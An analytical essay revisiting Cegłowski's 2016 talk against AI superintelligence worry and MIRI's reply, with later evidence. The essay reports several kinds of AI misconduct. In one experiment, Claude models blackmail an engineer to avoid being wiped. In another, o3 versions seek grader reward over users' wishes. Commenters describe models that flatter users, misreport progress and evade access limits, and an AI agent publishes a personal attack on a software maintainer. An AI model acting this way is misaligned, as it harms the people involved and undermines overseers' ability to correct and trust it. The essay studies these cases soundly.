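Graves's general objection to outside-view arguments starts from the risks of experiments. Anyone can safely test an idea about sandcastles, but testing an aeroplane may kill the pilot, and when a threat is to all of humanity, people have to rely heavily on argument. Graves therefore proposes that a useful argument is one that is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false.

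Graves illustrates this with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Calling someone a clown works equally well against both, but the reply "what you said implies 0 = 1" works only against the second, because subtracting 2 twice from both sides of his equation gives exactly that. Graves thinks "you sound like a cult" is too much like the insult.

His other example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred high-yielding wheat. If Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a critic could have answered that hardly anyone in history could truthfully make that claim. The critic could have said the same to any crank, so the answer wouldn't have helped anyone tell Borlaug from one.

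Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there are nine false claims to be saving the world for every true one, so that the odds of a given claim being true start at 1:9. Suppose also that 60% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones look cultish. For a claim that looks cultish, the odds become:

(1 × 0.6) : (9 × 0.9) = 0.6 : 8.1 = 1 : 13.5

The probability that the claim is true has dropped from 10% to about 7%. Now suppose that a careful critic finds a serious flaw in 5% of true claims and 90% of false ones. When the critic finds one, the odds become:

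(1 × 0.05) : (9 × 0.9) = 0.05 : 8.1 = 1 : 162

That is a probability of about 0.6%. If the same critic looks hard and finds nothing, the odds are 0.95 to 0.9, slightly better than even. On these numbers, people learn far more from checking the argument than from looking at the believers' robes.

Graves accepts that a crankish appearance should count for something. But he says that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once people have heard the reasons for a claim, they learn little more from who is making it. He also makes an outside-view argument of his own, saying that the believers look respectable anyway and listing ten AI researchers, among them Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

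Different numbers could easily support Cegłowski. If only 10% of true claims looked cultish, the look alone would cut the odds that a claim is true to 1:81. Neither man has counted how often true and false claims look cultish, so neither knows how well the look predicts that a claim is false.

Learned helplessness also reverses the result of Graves's test. The careful critic in the example is good at finding flaws, and Cegłowski says he isn't. For a listener who finds true and false claims about equally convincing, the robes are better evidence than the argument, and they still count as evidence after the listener has heard it.

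Graves also replies that people can safely miss every "first" when experiments are cheap, but that missing one is a "fatal flaw" when they aren't. This is reasonable, but it gives people a reason to act on a claim they still think improbable, because the stakes are so high. To distinguish this from the parlour trick, Graves would need to say how probable the disaster is, and he doesn't.

### The objections on LessWrong

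The member who posted the talk on LessWrong thought that most readers had missed its point. In this member's view, Cegłowski was arguing for a low prior, not trying to show that most of Bostrom's arguments are wrong. A low prior means starting from a very low probability and demanding far more evidence than anyone had yet produced before rearranging one's life around the idea. On this reading, ridicule and personal attacks don't refute anything, but they draw on rules of thumb that have a decent record of identifying bad ideas.

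Others in the thread weren't persuaded. One commenter accepted the low prior but said there was obviously enough evidence to overcome it, partly because so many important people had come to take alignment seriously. The commenter also said that someone who can't judge arguments shouldn't have an opinion either way. That is hard to do in practice, since a programmer deciding where to work, or whether to trust an employer's priorities, has to act on some opinion.

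People in the thread objected more sharply to how Cegłowski argued. They asked whether he would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare an answer, and said that calling the idea science fiction attacked its origins instead of its content. They also attacked his agnosticism, saying that nobody playing Russian roulette describes themselves as agnostic about where the bullet is. But the player knows that the gun is loaded, which is what Cegłowski doubts about AI.

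The reply's best objection used Cegłowski's own opening example. The physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the atmosphere could ignite instead of mocking the idea, and they needed no new experiments to do it. Cegłowski would presumably answer that they had a theory to calculate with. But the lack of a theory is a reason to try to develop one, which is roughly what MIRI said it was doing.

### Does fear of the future crowd out the present?

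Researchers can check the charge of distraction more directly than the charge of cultishness, and people still make it. *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* discusses that editorial alongside a *Washington Post* article in which critics thought the warnings "closer to a religion than research". The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made the distraction charge in November 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

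Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in 2024 in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Only the third experiment included all three questions.

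The frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

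The first experiment gives some support to Graves's guess that attention to one danger draws attention to others. The extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the rise was smaller and no longer significant after correction.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading five headlines, whereas Cegłowski was worried about the people who run the industry. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is about right in concluding that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

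*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at some of those wider effects. One version of the charge is that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which draw effort away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. Five headlines can't settle the separate question of whether fear of extinction gave them that influence.

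### Can anyone test the theory?

Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about and impossible to test with the technology of 2016. Graves concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". He says MIRI tries to avoid ungrounded speculation by working on several approaches at once and stating its ideas formally enough for critics to find the mistakes. He also mentions a research agenda associated with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah that concentrates on problems researchers can already study in existing systems.

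Researchers have since run many more experiments of that second kind. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*.

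The researchers suspected a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which it had no tools. When it was put in an unfamiliar situation with an email account, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and it did what an AI in such a story would do. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

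They then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
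| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to a human who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In the advice examples, the human has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model couldn't have passed by memorizing the right action. The model also did better than the others on a broader behaviour audit. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. When the researchers left out that revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

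In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail. The researchers think Claude had probably picked up its bad expectations from science fiction. Better science fiction, which Cegłowski had recommended for programmers, also helped the model.

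So at least part of the subject can now be tested by experiment, and a hypothesis about why a model misbehaves can be shown to be wrong. The experiments provide less evidence about Bostrom's theory. Some models that chose blackmail reasoned just as he would expect, that being shut down would prevent them from achieving their goal. But if a model was playing a character from a story, it may have reasoned that way because the character would. The 96% figure also doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Willison (2026) reposted a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the exercise was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

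The study is even less able to show that the method would work on a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues call that "still an unsolved problem", and say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But training on very similar dilemmas brought Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The researchers could discover this because a failure did no harm and they could try again. This kind of experiment can't reproduce a case in which the first failure is fatal.

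In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make Cegłowski's complaint against MIRI's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about present systems too, and that a theory which explains every result only afterwards is closer to theology than to science. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They also argue that when AIs blackmail or cheat, they show human failings, which are poor evidence for the book's claim that AIs will have alien motives.

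Readers replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable, and that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be alarming enough. Both replies are fair, but the first describes a theory that nobody can test until it is too late. *Teaching Claude Why* fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that developers make AI safer by finding faults and fixing them. That success is also consistent with MIRI's theory, which predicts that such fixes will fail later, so the result is little evidence for either view over the other.

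### Normal research, ten years on

In January 2017, Graves answered the charge of comic book ethics by admitting that people who took up the problem at that time might develop a hero complex. With luck, he wrote, "in ten years it will just feel like normal research".

He was largely right about the people doing the work. Kutasov and colleagues say their standard procedure is now to guess at the cause of a bad behaviour, test the guess, look for a fix that also works on situations outside the training data, then apply it to a large model and observe the results. Some of this work is routine enough to automate. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports early success using AI agents to correct a model's faults, and suggests that automated alignment training could soon be practical. It also warns that its tests are "only proxies" for misbehaviour in the real world.

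But the research became normal largely by turning to observable faults in current models, while the problem that worried Graves in 2017 remains unsolved. Cegłowski was also mainly mocking an industry "full of rich dudes who think they are Batman", not researchers. Orderly laboratory procedure isn't evidence that the people in charge have stopped thinking that way.

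## How is the exchange remembered, and what has happened since on the disputed points?

People have gone on reading, quoting and arguing with Cegłowski's talk for ten years. Hardly anyone seems to have discussed MIRI's reply.

### A talk that keeps coming back

In December 2016 a Boing Boing post praised Cegłowski's "expert puncturing" of the case for alarm. Its writer was evidently the novelist Cory Doctorow, since he mentions writing *Rapture of the Nerds* with Charlie Stross. He suggested that the story of AI appeals to the very rich because it lets them regard a growing gap between rich and poor as natural, inevitable and even beneficial. His example was the self-cleaning toilet, whose profits never reach the cleaners it displaces.

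A week later, on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell recommended the talk as "really good on silly claims by philosophers about AI". But in *Frankenstein's Children*, Farrell (2016) wrote that Cegłowski was "flat out wrong" to say that English-language science fiction has hardly any humility about technology, and gave a long list of counterexamples, including Ursula Le Guin, J. G. Ballard, Octavia Butler and Philip K. Dick. Some of his readers liked the talk less, and one called it shallow and erratic. Another found it odd that Cegłowski had made an exception for Stanley Kubrick, because HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a good example of an AI whose designers didn't make it safe enough. That reader has a point, since stories with the humility Cegłowski wants are often about machines that people fail to control.

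The talk drew 580 comments that month on Hacker News, a forum owned by Y Combinator, and another 248 in November 2018. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a discussion of Bostrom's book, added a link to the talk. In February 2021 a British blogger wrote that he had re-read the Idle Words transcript "over and over again". Two more recommendations appeared within a day of each other in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. A web developer in Iceland linked to the transcript and called it "Still accurate". (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023), which takes its title from a line Cegłowski quotes near the end, reprinted much of the transcript as "helpful context" for thinking about AI.

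In August 2024, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI, spent 93 minutes going through the 45-minute talk in Doom Debates' *Maciej Ceglowski, Pinboard Founder, Says the Idea of Superintelligence “Eats Smart People”* (2024). He called himself a long-time fan of Cegłowski's writing and described the talk as "impressively ahead of its time", since the debate had heated up only in the last few years. He spent nearly 24 minutes on recursive self-improvement alone, and took about 40 minutes to reach Cegłowski's arguments against the superintelligence scenario.

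The talk returned to Hacker News on 1 June 2026 and started another long thread. The next day, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* featured it again, quoting Cegłowski's remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation leaves out the words that follow, "given our current technology". The omission matters because Anthropic had published its experiments on blackmail the month before.

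Around the same time, a commenter in the Hacker News thread submitted MIRI's reply to the forum. When a mirror site copied the page, the submission had no comments and only the one point that every submission starts with. Apart from MIRI's own newsletter, there is little sign that anyone has cited or discussed the reply, and Cegłowski doesn't appear to have answered it. Graves had written that the two of them would need "a longer back-and-forth" to agree on which questions were crucial, but there is no sign that they had one.

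The talk has drawn more attention because it is funny and needs no introduction, while the reply is a numbered list for people who remember the talk well. But readers keep arriving at Graves's answers on their own. In the June 2026 thread, three readers made similar replies without mentioning Graves. One suggested that Hawking could make some money and pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. Another described zookeepers who spend months teaching a tiger to walk into a carrier for food, the kind of reward training Graves had recommended for Einstein's cat. A third listed eight of Cegłowski's arguments with a counterargument for each.

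### What readers made of it in 2026

The commenters in that thread aren't a representative sample, but they knew what had happened since the talk. Several thought Cegłowski had been right about the industry's leaders. In 2016 he described Altman as "entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch", and said Altman had teams working on reinventing cities and was secretly doing political work to swing that year's election. He predicted that such behaviour would provoke a backlash from people who don't like being manipulated. One reader quoted the passage and wrote, "How right the author was." Another thought that manipulation was no longer the only reason for the backlash.

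Altman was a good example because he had helped found OpenAI less than a year before the talk, though Cegłowski introduces him only as the head of Y Combinator. The passage is vague as a forecast, since powerful people in most industries eventually annoy the public. It has aged well mainly because Cegłowski asked what sort of people would control the technology when much of the debate was about the technology itself.

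Readers also liked his emphasis on misuse. One said AI had turned out easier to build than people expected and easier to align than they feared, and added, "It's the humans using the AI that are hard to control." Someone replied that this was premature, because current systems flatter their users, misreport their own progress, get around access restrictions and behave differently when they notice a test. Another reader accepted Cegłowski's point about people exploiting people but thought it was a terrible reason to ignore a different danger.

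The cat examples found less support. One reader called the Einstein version "hilariously bad", arguing that cat owners regularly get unwilling cats into carriers because they are cleverer than cats. A defender replied that drugging an animal or luring it with food is still brute force, and the thread then argued about what brute force means. Cegłowski's example does show that intelligence doesn't let people reason with a cat, but owners can still get the cat to the vet without reasoning with it.

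A few comments were about things neither side had foreseen. Cegłowski compared the AI in Bostrom's scenarios to a genie, which grants wishes so literally that people regret them. One reader observed that language models are roughly the opposite, good at understanding what people mean but often bad at carrying it out. Another said nobody had predicted the real problems, which were flattery, confident mistakes, and the need for square miles of data centres and far too much training data. That is unfair to Cegłowski on the data, which he discussed at length.

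### Simple networks and a hard theorem

In his argument from actual AI, published on Idle Words, Cegłowski credited AI's successes to data and simple networks rather than radical advances in algorithms, and he didn't think such systems worked in the way the superintelligence scenario needed. A reader in the 2026 thread dismissed the argument with "this didn't age well".

Cegłowski's description of how AI would progress has aged very well. Today's leading models are enormous networks that repeat a few kinds of layer many times, and developers first train them on huge quantities of text. Building them didn't require a theory of the mind or a program that rewrote its own code. But Cegłowski did underrate algorithms. As another reader pointed out, much of the improvement has come from new network designs and from reinforcement learning. The most important new design is the transformer, which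 Google researchers introduced the year after the talk. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

The suggestion that such methods would stay far from anything like superintelligence turned out to be wrong. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1991. The proof also settles two other famous problems in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle around. People had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer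 check every step, followed a day later.

Proving one theorem doesn't make the models superintelligent, and it didn't require them to improve themselves. So Cegłowski could still say that adding data doesn't produce *recursive* improvement. But retraining on more data, which he had treated as a poor substitute for the kind of progress Bostrom feared, turned out to be a very effective way to make a system more capable. The data doesn't all have to come from people, either. A model can attempt mathematical problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check, much as AlphaGo learned from games against itself.

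Graves disagreed with Cegłowski on this point, answering in MIRI's post that research should start early either way. That was a safe answer, but the reply alone gave readers in 2017 no more reason than Cegłowski's talk did to expect that data-trained networks would soon be proving theorems.

### Graves's five cruxes

Graves ended his reply by listing five things he believed, and said he would be "much more sympathetic" to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any of them:

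1. An agent's values are independent of its capability, so it can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computation leads to more power.
3. Extra computation helps a system to improve itself, and the gains can feed on one another, so that each doubling takes something more like weeks than years.
4. Companies stand to make a lot of money from autonomous agents that roughly maximize whatever objective people give them.
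5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain that general problem-solving doesn't need, so a problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

Asking for all five at once is demanding. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that they are all true:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

**Power without benevolence.** Graves says only that an AI could be powerful without being benevolent, and by now that is hard to doubt. In February 2026 an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, for refusing its code. Willison reported that the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice, and later posted an apology. Shambaugh said that an AI had tried "to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation". It is hard to know how much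 of this was its owner's idea, but the agent could write both software and a personal attack, and that ability didn't make it benevolent. Anthropic's blackmail experiments also support Graves's point, since extra training changed the model's conduct without anyone having to make it more intelligent.

It is harder to say whether greater capability *tends* to bring benevolence. Anthropic's later models are more capable than Claude Opus 4 and never blackmail anyone on the company's test, but Anthropic had also trained them to behave better, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

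The record since 2017 supports Graves on computation and power. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that when one of Google DeepMind's models, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the company's own trend predicted, the company credited more computing power and more organizational investment. Graves had also admitted in a footnote that all the computing power in the universe couldn't break a 2048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility.

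But a more capable system isn't necessarily more powerful, because its rivals may have improved too. If everyone's computing power doubles, nobody gains an advantage. A reader in the 2026 thread argued that any superintelligence would arise in a world already full of strong AI systems, working for governments and companies that could keep it in check. Graves's "other things being equal" excludes this case, but a takeover would require one system to get far ahead of the rest.

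The disagreement over doubling times matters most to the scenario Cegłowski was attacking. Graves doesn't say what is supposed to double, but whatever it is, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year if it doubled every month, compared with twofold if it doubled every year.

The best recent figures come from the laboratories. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that delivers models to users.

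The success rate doubled in seven months, but this isn't the kind of doubling Graves meant. A success rate can't go above 100%, so it has at most one more doubling left, and it measures how much work people can hand over, not how fast the systems are improving. Suppose, generously, that a laboratory's research consisted entirely of tasks like these, and that agents did 46% of the work in no time at all. People would still have to do the other 54%, so the research would go less than twice as fast:

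1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.85

The same calculation shows why the question is still open. If the agents could do 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. So a laboratory could see modest gains for a long time and very large ones soon afterwards. But this assumes that nothing else is in short supply. One reader in the 2026 thread imagined telling an AI to build a hundred improved versions of itself, train them all and have the best three do the same. He thought it would run out of hardware, and that human researchers would probably have used the hardware better.

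Google DeepMind's figures are consistent with that. AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt, but the company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Its internal measure of capability was rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But a month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

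Things may have changed in a month, but both statements can be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps to build its successors, which clearly happens. The October report was about whether this had made progress accelerate, and a feedback loop can contribute a lot to steady progress without accelerating it. Graves was right that machines would help to improve machines. The joke robot's weekend is still a caricature, and nobody has yet shown a doubling time measured in weeks.

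**Agents that maximize.** Graves was right about the incentive to build autonomous agents. OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and companies sell agents because they work without constant supervision. This does not settle whether the agents maximize anything. Customers pay for finished work, and a system can finish a great deal of it without pursuing any goal beyond the current task.

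In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a tendency of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that learns to do good work and one that learns to seek high scores may behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

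This kind of training can push a model to pursue its score, even against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve. That is close to what Graves feared, and it can happen without a programmer writing "maximize" anywhere. But preferring the grader when its wishes conflict with those people's is a much weaker tendency than maximizing a score by every available means. The experiment used versions of o3 without safety training, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in models that companies sell.

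Graves described a problem solver without empathy before large language models arrived, and the description fits them poorly. He mentions mirror neurons, brain cells that may help people understand each other, as an example of something a machine could lack. But a network that learns from human writing also learns how people describe grief, guilt and kindness, because predicting the next word of a novel or a letter depends on such things. Building such a model with no knowledge of empathy would probably take extra work.

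Graves still has a case, because knowing about empathy isn't the same as having it, and a confidence trickster needs that knowledge too. Models that could discuss ethics fluently still chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests until the company trained them further. But a little training on advice about other people's dilemmas nearly eliminated this behavior in one of them, presumably because it had already learned a great deal about right and wrong. It is still easier to build a system without restraint than with it, but for the systems people have actually built, the difference may be smaller than Graves expected.
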